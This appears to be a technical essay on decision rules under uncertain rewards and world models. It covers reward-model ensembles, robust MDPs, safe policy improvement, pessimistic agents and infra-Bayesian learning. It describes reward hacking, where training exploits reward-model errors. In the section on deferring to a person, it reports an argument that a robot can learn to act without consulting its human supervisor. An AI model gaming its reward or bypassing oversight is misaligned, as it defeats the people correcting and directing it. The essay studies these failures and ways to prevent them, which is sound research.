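Developers commonly train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. To limit how far the model drifts from the original, they subtract from the score β times a measure of how much its answers have changed. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. If the reward model has errors, training tends to favor answers that it wrongly scores highly, and the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking.

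In 2023, Coste and co-authors proposed training several reward models and combining their scores in one of three ways:

- Mean: average the scores.
- Worst case: use the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Coste and co-authors (2023) found that the more pessimistic methods reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and co-authors (2023) reached similar conclusions but noticed that all members of an ensemble can share the same error. If five reward models all overrate long answers, the lowest of their scores does too. They also found that taking the lowest score could perform worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

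All three methods rank answers by giving each one a single number. Training pushes the system towards the answer with the highest number, so it never learns that two answers were incomparable.

### One formula for the three methods

Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single formula. They treat the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The answer's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

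score = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting p = Q* Z exp(r/β) into the divergence gives

β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − E_Q[r] − β log Z.

The two E_Q[r] terms cancel, which leaves β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary chooses Q* and

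score = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is an exponential average, in which low scores count for more than high ones. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

score = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of skew. When β is very large, only the mean remains. As β approaches zero, the adversary can shift its weight almost for free and the score approaches the lowest member's. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if p is a normal distribution.

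Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 4 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance 2.56:

| β | Exponential average | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

Suppose all ten models score a second answer 2. The exponential average ranks it above the first answer once β falls below about 1.44, but the approximation does so only below about 1.07. Between those values, the approximation is too lenient on the first answer because it ignores skew. This matters because reward hacking might show up as this kind of skew, with a few models scoring an answer low while the rest score it high. At β = 0.25, the approximation is too harsh and gives the first answer a lower score than any model does.

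Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%, and skew estimates are worse.

The formula shows how the methods are related, but not that any of them is right. Hahami and colleagues use the same β to limit the adversary and the language model for simplicity, but the two values could differ. They also derive an optimistic version from different assumptions, with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises an answer's score. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on the danger of reward hacking, not on the mathematics. The paper reports no training runs.

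### Where the scores depart from dominance

The complete rules discussed earlier never rank an option below one that it dominates, but the variance penalty can. Suppose two reward models give one answer 2 and 2, and another 2 and 6. The second answer dominates, but with λ = 1 it scores 4 − 4 = 0 while the first scores 2, so it loses because one model gives it a higher score. The full exponential average avoids this, since raising any model's score can only raise the result. With β = 1/2, it gives the second answer about 2.35.

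The variance also depends on each model's arbitrary zero point. If two models score answer A (5, 5) and answer B (6, 4), the penalty favours A. Subtracting 2 from all of the first model's scores for this prompt changes the scores to (3, 5) for A and (4, 4) for B, so the penalty favours B. Comparing pairs of answers cannot determine which zero point is correct. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing one reference answer and subtracting each model's score for it from all of that model's scores.

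A third difficulty, which affects the exponential average too, is that training combines the models' scores separately for each answer, whereas dominance between policies depends on returns over all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One reward model scores a policy's answers to them 0 and 4, and another scores them 4 and 0. Both models score each of a rival policy's answers 1. The first policy averages 2 under both models and the rival averages 1, so the first dominates. But taking the worst case for each answer gives the first policy 0 and the rival 1, and the exponential average with β = 1 gives them 0.67 and 1, so both methods rank the rival higher.

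This caution makes sense if one model could be right about some prompts and the other right about the rest. The set of rewards should then include those that switch between the models by prompt, and the first policy no longer dominates. But a developer who believes that one model is right about every prompt should combine returns for whole policies.

### What recent experiments measured

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses variance to set a penalty instead of subtracting it from the score. The more the reward models disagree about an answer, the more the method penalizes the language model for changing how often it gives that answer. In a simulation with three possible answers, the worst one had the noisiest score. Ordinary training did worse than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 runs, and variance-aware training in 0.15%.

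The paper also proves that the variance-aware method is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up below its starting point. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random noise centred on zero. That assumption rules out the shared errors that Eisenstein and co-authors found.

The same paper tested the method on three small language models. For each pairing of a language model and a reward source, 80 copies were trained with the method and 80 without it. Results varied consistently less between copies trained with the method, which is evidence of reliability more than of better answers. For one language model, the "true" reward was another reward model's score, and for the other two it was the midpoint of a range given by a prompted language model. If the models that supplied the "true" rewards shared the ensemble's errors, the experiment could not have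 detected them.

There is also a slip in the theory. The paper gives the best policy as proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/βσ²(y)), where π₀ is the original policy and R the estimated reward. By this formula, adding the same constant to all the scores would change the policy. Solving the stated problem gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp([R(y) − m]/βσ²(y) − 1),

where m is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. A constant added to every score is then also added to m and cancels. The training algorithm does not use the incorrect formula, so the experiments are unaffected.

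Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators do. She reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with existing methods. She tested the method on small grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models, and the annotators were also simulated. The method assumes that a reward function is most wrong where estimates disagree most, so it does not protect against errors that all the estimates and annotators share.

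Disagreement can also be a reason to offer more than one answer. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) draw several answers from a policy and a reward function at random, then score only the answer that does best under that function. Suppose two equally likely reward functions each accept a different answer. A policy that always gives the same answer succeeds half the time, however many are drawn, while one that chooses between the two at random succeeds three times in four with two draws. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that in cases like this the best policy chooses with equal probability among the answers that are best under each reward function. This method keeps several E-admissible answers in use, but it needs probabilities for the reward functions and helps only if somebody can pick the best answer afterwards.

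### Stopping when improvement is no longer certain

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) proposes a rule closer to dominance. It treats reward functions as vectors and assumes that the true one lies within a known angle θ of the proxy, the reward function used in training.

A step in training changes the policy's visit frequencies by a vector d. Because returns are linear in these frequencies, the step improves the return under a reward function r exactly when r · d is positive, that is, when the angle between them is less than 90°. The step therefore improves the return under every candidate if the angle between d and the proxy is less than 90° − θ. Early in training, steps can follow the proxy closely. Later, the policy reaches the limits of the possible frequencies, and each step has to turn further away from the proxy. Training stops when the angle reaches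 90° − θ, which is 60° for θ = 30°.

Every step up to that point leads to a policy that dominates the previous one over the whole set of candidates. Dominance is transitive, so the final policy dominates the original. The rule also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number changes the length of its arrow but not its direction.

But further improvement may still be possible after stopping. Suppose the delivery robot now follows Edge and its proxy leaves out the lawn. Moving towards Shortcut would increase the proxy reward but would be worse if c is above 1, so a robot that requires certain improvement stops. Yet the lottery between Shortcut and Path is better than Edge for every c. The rule tests only the direction training was taking, so it may miss a safe improvement elsewhere. It also needs a value for θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if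 the developer underestimates how wrong the proxy is.

### Deferring to a person

An AI system could also leave the choice to a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds on a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot can carry out a new act x, keep the status quo o, or defer to a human who chooses between them. The robot is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

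If the human has a single utility function and always chooses the better act, the robot never does worse on average by deferring than by choosing alone. As in Good's theorem about free evidence, this is because the human picks the better act in each case, while the robot alone would have to pick one act for all cases. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is sure of her utilities should not defer, because deferring would only give her the chance to choose wrongly. An uncertain robot should defer if the average gain from her knowledge is greater than the average loss from her mistakes.

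Now suppose the human has two utility functions. Act x is worth 8 under the first and 3 under the second, while act o is worth 4 under the first and 6 under the second, so neither act dominates the other. If she has to choose, she may take a weighted average of the two utilities, with weights that vary a little each time. She picks x when the weight on the first utility is above 3/7. If that weight is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks x about 76% of the time.

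A robot that assumes she has a single utility function concludes that x is worth 5.5, that o is worth 5, and that she makes a mistake 24% of the time. It expects 5.38 from deferring and 5.5 from acting, so it acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make a rational person look irrational, and so can teach a robot to avoid supervision. They call current alignment methods flawed from the start, because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable.

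Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting people report that two acts are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions. The robot then compares acts by dominance or by whether they are best under at least one of these functions, and they relate these rules to maximality and E-admissibility. If the robot defers, the human keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposed act is better, much as Bewley's rule recommends. They prove that if the human chooses rationally, no other action dominates deferring to her.

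That guarantee is limited, because deferring need not dominate the other actions either. In the example, the human would keep o, so deferring yields (4, 6) and acting at once yields (8, 3). Maximality permits both. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action, but this extra rule does not follow from dominance. A designer who wants the robot to ask has to add a rule that it must defer whenever its options are incomparable. The robot may then ask very often, since several utility functions are harder to learn than one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect the added uncertainty to make deferring more frequent.

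## What happens when the candidates are world models?

The dominance tests for uncertain rewards were fairly simple because a policy's return is linear in the reward function. Sets of world models are harder to work with because the return is not linear in the probabilities that govern how the world responds to the policy.

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each state after taking an action in the current state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ again shrinks a reward for each step of delay.

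In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set. It looks for the policy π with the highest value of

min over f of V(π, f),

where V(π, f) is the policy's return under the transition probabilities f. This is Γ-maximin, with policies as the options.

### Two ways to average worlds

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong without linearity. An agent comes back to a junction every second step. One road leads to a depot where it earns 1, and the other earns it nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can pick a road at random the first time, see where it leads, and take the road to the depot from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy has an expected return of 4.29 in either world.

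Suppose a coin toss before the start decides which of the two worlds the agent is in. This is a mixture in the sense used so far, and the policy is still worth 4.29. Averaging the transition probabilities instead gives a third world, where each road leads to the depot with probability 1/2 on every visit. The agent has nothing to learn there, and every policy returns 2.37.

If the agent could take a fixed payment worth 3 instead, the learning policy would dominate the payment under the two original worlds but do worse than it in the third. Checking only the extremes is therefore not enough with transition probabilities, although in the coin problem an analyst only had to check the two ends of the range for p.

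### Rectangular sets

A set of world models is rectangular if the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of every other state. The following story takes its numbers from another of Grand-Clément's examples. The chance of rain tomorrow is p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A trader is equally likely to start in either of two states. In the first, her stall is full of ice cream, which earns 1 if it's dry and 0 if it rains. In the second, her stall is empty, and she can either leave it empty and earn 0 or stock umbrellas, which earn 1 if it rains and lose 1 if it doesn't.

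| What she does with an empty stall | Expected value | Lowest value, same p in both states | Lowest value, separate p in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it empty | (1 − p)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocks umbrellas | p/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tosses a coin to decide | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The coin toss guarantees 0.25 because umbrellas do well in exactly the weather that ruins ice cream. A rectangular set leaves out this link. It includes a world in which rain is certain if the trader has ice cream and impossible if her stall is empty, though nobody believes the weather depends on her stock. A trader who plans for the worst case in that set leaves the stall empty and gives up the guaranteed 0.25.

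The extra worlds also weaken filters. The coin toss dominates a flat payment of 0.2 when all states share one p, but not when each state has its own p, because the toss could then be worth −0.25.

Analysts accept these strange worlds because rectangularity makes planning much faster. If the set is not rectangular, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays practical as the problem grows. An imaginary adversary who picks the worst world has to weigh harm in one state against harm in another. In a rectangular set, the adversary can treat each state separately, much as an agent can choose its action in each state separately. The lowest value v(s) of a policy from each state s then satisfies

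v(s) = min over f of Σ π(a | s) f(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. An analyst can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, as in backward induction. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove 99% of it.

### Why analysts rarely list the non-dominated policies

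Listing every non-dominated policy would require comparing policies with one another, and rectangularity does not make those comparisons easy. Checking whether one policy dominates another requires finding its smallest lead over the other under any model. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) proved in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that finding this lead is NP-hard even when the set is rectangular. It involves searching for a single model that is bad for the first policy and good for the second, although both may pass through the same states.

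The number of policies is a further obstacle. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, policies that always take the same action in a given state. Allowing random choices or choices that depend on the past adds infinitely many more.

If the set is a small ensemble, such as five trained world models, an analyst can easily compare two policies by calculating each one's return under every model. There are still too many policies to compare them all, so researchers usually look for one policy with a guarantee.

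### Testing a new policy against the current one

A hospital or company already has a policy in use, called the baseline, and may only want to know whether it can safely replace it. Petrik and colleagues call a new policy safe if its true return is guaranteed to be at least as high as the baseline's. They look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over f of [V(π, f) − V(b, f)],

where b is the baseline. The baseline scores 0 against itself, so the maximum is never negative. If the true transition probabilities are in the set, the chosen policy is therefore safe. This is Bewley's status quo rule with a way of choosing among several improvements, which is to take the one whose smallest gain is largest.

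The usual test is stricter. It accepts a new policy only if the policy's lowest return is at least as high as the baseline's highest, which is interval dominance again. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the baseline returns −10 or 10, depending on an unknown transition. A new policy faces the same transition but does better at an earlier step, so it returns −9 or 11. The new policy returns 1 more in both cases, but the usual test keeps the baseline because −9 is less than 10.

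Maximising the smallest gain can still overlook an improvement. In another of their examples, the baseline returns 2 in one world and 1 in another. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and a second returns 2 and 2. Both alternatives dominate the baseline, but the smallest gain from each is 0, the same as from keeping the baseline. An analyst choosing among only these three could therefore keep the dominated baseline, unless a dominance filter removes it first. Choosing between the two alternatives with equal probability gains 0.5 on average in each world, which is why Petrik and colleagues search among randomised policies.

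The test keeps a good baseline more often than a poor one. In the energy study, a government would have grounds to replace all but ten of the 243 portfolios. The test always keeps a baseline that is the single best policy under at least one model, however badly it does under the rest.

Whether a new policy passes also depends on the amount of data. Petrik and colleagues bound the error in the estimated transition probabilities after N observations of an action in a state. With 20 states, four actions and 95% confidence, the total error across all next states is at most about √(42.5/N). This error can never exceed 2, so ten observations of each action in each state rule out no transition probabilities. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 4,250 observations of each action in each state, or 340,000 altogether. With less data, the set of candidate models is wide and few new policies will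 pass.

Because the exact problem is NP-hard, Petrik and colleagues also propose a shortcut that assumes the baseline's own transition probabilities are known exactly. This is reasonable if the data came from running the baseline, but the guarantee depends on the assumption being true. They tested the shortcut on a simulated website and on electricity trading with a battery. In the website problem, averaged over 40 runs, it improved on the baseline even with few samples, while trusting the estimated model outright could do significantly worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, it did best in most cases, but there were only five runs. These are average gains, so they don't show how often each method kept the baseline.

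### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The baseline test protects against doing worse than the current policy. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) present an agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers cannot describe in advance. Unlike most agents above, it assigns probabilities to its world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. It uses these probabilities only to choose its set of models, adding them from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case over that set.

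Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. With β = 0.8, the agent plans for the worst of the first two. With β = 0.95 it also includes the third, and with β = 0.98 it includes all four.

An agent this cautious would never try anything new, so it can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It asks if, under those models, the mentor's policy looks better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible value. An ordinary Γ-maximin agent would be indifferent in that case and could choose any policy.

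Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero. The agent may also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to take the first more than half the time.

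Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Consider a trap model, which matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w is the trap model's prior probability, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w.

The proof has three steps:

- Until E happens, the trap model and the true model predict the same things, so evidence cannot separate them and the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed.
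- While the trap model's probability is above 1 − β, the agent's set must include it. Any policy that causes E at once then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.
- The true model's probability can fall through bad luck, and the trap model's falls with it. By a standard inequality, the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Falling from w to 1 − β means c = w/(1 − β), which gives the bound.

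The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, because this would raise the true model's probability along with the trap model's.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the trap model, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter satisfy the first assumption by including every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory. To conclude that a disaster will probably never happen, one must also trust the mentor not to cause it. With so many models, the agent is impossible to run except in very simple cases, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

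The proof does not depend on E being bad, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid unprecedented successes that are equally simple, unless the mentor causes them first.

### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs complete world models. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of models, and the agent can put probabilities on the hypotheses but not on the models inside them. In the simplest case, if hypothesis Hᵢ has probability wᵢ, a policy's value is

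Σ wᵢ × min over f in Hᵢ of V(π, f).

If every hypothesis contains a single model, this is ordinary expected value. If one hypothesis contains all the models, it is Γ-maximin.

The theory also changes how an agent learns. Recall the bet on the two urns, which wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white, with k black marbles out of ten in X and 10 − k in Y. A Γ-maximin agent would pay not to learn which urn the coin selected. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to bet in either case, and learns that the coin selected X, keeps counting what its plan would have earned from Y:

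Bet: 1/2 × (0.4k − 1) + 1/2 × (3 − 0.4k) = 1 for every k.

Refuse: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (3 − 0.4k), which is −0.5 when k = 10.

It therefore bets as planned and has no reason to avoid the evidence. The objection to binding promises applies here too. The coin has ruled out urn Y, so it is not obvious why Y should still matter.

### The infra-Bayesian experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it mainly on bandits, which are repeated choices between options with random payouts, like slot machines. When the agent's hypotheses contained no sets, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

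In one two-armed bandit test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step, so past payouts don't help predict future ones. Neither arm dominates the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of these choose the first arm. They acknowledge that this comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

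Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. The agent already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested whether it could model a world that responds to its policy, not how it handles unknown probabilities.

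The third and most informative test has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world. A Thompson sampling agent acts on one model drawn at random from its beliefs, while the other agents choose whichever arm looks best.

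| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
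| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. It does much worse when most worlds are safe. Its regret of 39.6 is almost the maximum of 40, so it learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided that arm nearly every time. The Bayesian agent occasionally met a catastrophe, but even if it had lost the full 960 in every risky run, this would have added only about 10 per run on average.

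A Bayesian agent would not need an accurate prior to stay safe here. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of the big loss on each pull of the trapped arm. If q is the probability that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth about 0.7 − 10q and the other 0.3, so the agent should avoid the better-paying arm whenever q is above 4%. A prior of 50%, or even 5%, would have made it cautious from the start. The experiment shows the danger of a confidently wrong prior more than a general weakness of priors.

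### How fast can such an agent learn?

These small problems leave open whether an infra-Bayesian agent could learn efficiently from many possible hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) answered this for robust bandits in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In a robust bandit, the true hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of outcome distributions. The learner doesn't know this hypothesis, and in every round an adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set.

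Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the best guarantee, which is the reward an agent could be sure of if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This is a modest standard. In Aryal and colleagues' first test, the best guarantee is 0.4, so an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret even if the other arm would have yielded 0.7.

The learner keeps playing the arm that seems to have the best guarantee until the average outcome falls clearly outside its estimate of the possible outcomes. It then widens that estimate and chooses again. Over T rounds, its total regret grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, roughly halving when the number of rounds quadruples. No learner can achieve a better rate on these problems. The computing time also grows at a manageable rate.

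The result holds only for a narrow class of problems. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), rewards must be linear, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), if the arms form a general shape with flat sides, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

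Bandits have no states to move between, so the result does not cover Markov decision processes. Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds in 2025 for a broader setting that includes these processes, but did not show that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time.

### What if the truth is outside the set?

The common objection to all these methods is that they protect an agent only from worlds it has already considered. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trapped arm because its programmers had included the trap in its hypotheses. If they hadn't thought of it, the agent would have pulled the arm with the higher reward, as any other learner would.

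One reply is that the set only needs to contain a model close to the true one. If the true transition probabilities differ only slightly from that model's, every policy's return is also close to what the model predicts. Petrik and colleagues give bounds on the difference. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the transition probabilities out of each state are off by a total of 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the return can be off by up to 0.9, on a scale from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, it can be off by up to 99, on a scale from −100 to 100. The reply therefore works for agents that look a few steps ahead, but the bound is too loose to be much use for agents that plan for the distant future.

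Another reply is to use a set so large that it must contain the true model. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows every world that a computer program could simulate, so the agent can avoid a disaster that its designer never imagined. But nobody can compute with a set that large, and the objection applies again to a smaller one.

Kosoy and Pathak add that there may be no set large enough when the world contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice plays a strategy from the class and Bob has to play one from outside it to do well, Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

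The infra-Bayesian reply is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. "The second arm pays at least 40% of the time" can be true even if the world is far too complicated for the agent to model, for example because it contains other agents, and it is enough to guarantee an average of 0.4. This is the most promising of the replies because it requires only one true statement instead of a full description, but that statement must still be among the agent's hypotheses. If the second arm really pays 20% of the time, the guarantee fails. A statement weak enough to be certainly true, such as that the arm's payoff is never negative, would not help the agent choose.

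## Can a set or ensemble of models be read as probabilities?

The filtering rules depend only on whether the models agree, so they never use the share of models that favour an option. If eight of ten models favour an option, whether an agent may give it an 80% chance of being the best depends on what the set represents. The set can be a state of belief in its own right, a list of candidates that each have a probability, or a sample whose members an analyst can count like survey answers.

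### Sets as states of belief

Walley interprets a set through the prices at which an agent would trade. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if our coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Buying the ticket for less than 0.28 beats doing nothing at every p in the range, and so does selling it for more than 0.70. Between those prices the agent need not trade. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a precise probability, which is a single fair price at which the agent would either buy or sell.

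The statistician Bruno de Finetti assumed there was no gap between the two prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he held that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory without it. The assumption seems too strong, since a person who won't pay 0.45 for the ticket may not want to sell it for 0.45 either.

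But dropping the demand makes prices a poorer guide to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports Jon Williamson's objection that people might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, and we would then learn nothing about their beliefs from their refusals. Mark Kaplan answers that forcing people to name a number doesn't give them a reason for it.

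Levi starts from conflict instead of prices. In his view, an agent can be torn between several probabilities, as a committee can, and may then treat more than one ranking of the options as permissible. He distinguishes this from having a precise belief that is hard to put into words. The distinction matters for Ellsberg's urn. As Katie Steele points out, someone with a hidden precise probability would still choose according to it, and no single probability supports both of the popular choices. The choices therefore make sense only if the belief is indeterminate.

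James Joyce describes the set as a committee inside one person's head. Each member holds one of the precise opinions that the evidence allows, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Belief dominance then works like a vote that passes if at least one member votes in favour and none votes against. Counting the votes would be pointless, because the committee has a member for every value of p in the range and the evidence gives them no weights.

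A set of models can show differences in what agents know that a single probability can't. An agent that knows a coin is fair and an agent that knows nothing about it might both give heads a probability of 1/2, but the first agent's set would contain only p = 0.5, while the second's would contain every p from 0 to 1. However, the width of this range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence an agent has, because two good witnesses who contradict each other provide plenty of evidence and leave the range wide.

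Some statisticians who use credal sets assume instead that one member is the true distribution and that the agent doesn't know which. This assumption is natural for a coin, which has a bias that more tosses would reveal, but less so for the long-run effects of a donation, where there may be no correct probability.

### Can a score reward an honest range?

People who report precise probabilities can receive scores that make honesty their best policy. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the result. A forecast of x costs (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

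p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. A score is strictly proper if an honest report always does better in expectation than any other report.

Trading prices lack this property. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a bookmaker who gives an event a probability of 0.50 but expects a customer to give it 0.75. The bookmaker does best by announcing 0.70 and selling the bet at that inflated price.

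The same paper proves that no continuous score that gives each report a single number is strictly proper for ranges. In its examples, judging a range by whichever end is closer to the result lets a forecaster avoid any penalty by always reporting 0 to 1. Adding the width of the range to the penalty overcorrects. A report of 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while a report of exactly 0.5 receives 1/4, so a forecaster whose honest range is 0.25 to 0.75 does better by reporting 0.5.

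No other scoring formula for ranges would help if precise forecasts receive their usual Brier penalties. Suppose the honest range 0.28 to 0.70 receives a penalty of 0.25 on heads. A precise forecast of 0.5 receives 0.25 on either heads or tails. If the range's penalty on tails is at least 0.25, an honest forecaster loses nothing by reporting 0.5 instead. If it is lower, someone who believes 0.5 does better by reporting the range. The same problem arises with any other heads penalty between 0 and 1, because some precise forecast has the same one. Penalties outside those limits fail when compared with a forecast of 0 or 1.

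This is awkward for anyone who thinks beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth. Joyce holds that view and also defends sets of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he cannot hold both views.

One reply is that the forecaster's report is a choice made under a set of models, so the result depends on the decision rule. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require an honest report to be at least as good as every other report under all the forecaster's models. They prove that only a score that is the same for every report can meet this condition. The condition is demanding because belief dominance would have to rank the honest report above every rival. Supporters of belief dominance use it to filter out options, so they would not be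 surprised that it fails to do this.

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the impossibility by using two penalties. The penalty for the lower end r is (1 − r)² on heads and 1 + r² on tails. At a probability of heads p, its expected value is

(1 − r)² + 2r(1 − p),

which is largest at the lowest p in the forecaster's range. A forecaster who uses Γ-maximin minimises that worst value, and does so by setting r equal to the lowest p, here 0.28. A mirror-image penalty brings out the upper end. Adding the two penalties together would spoil the result. A forecaster who knew nothing would pay 2 for honestly reporting 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5. So Seidenfeld and colleagues compare reports by the lower penalty and use the upper one only to break ties.

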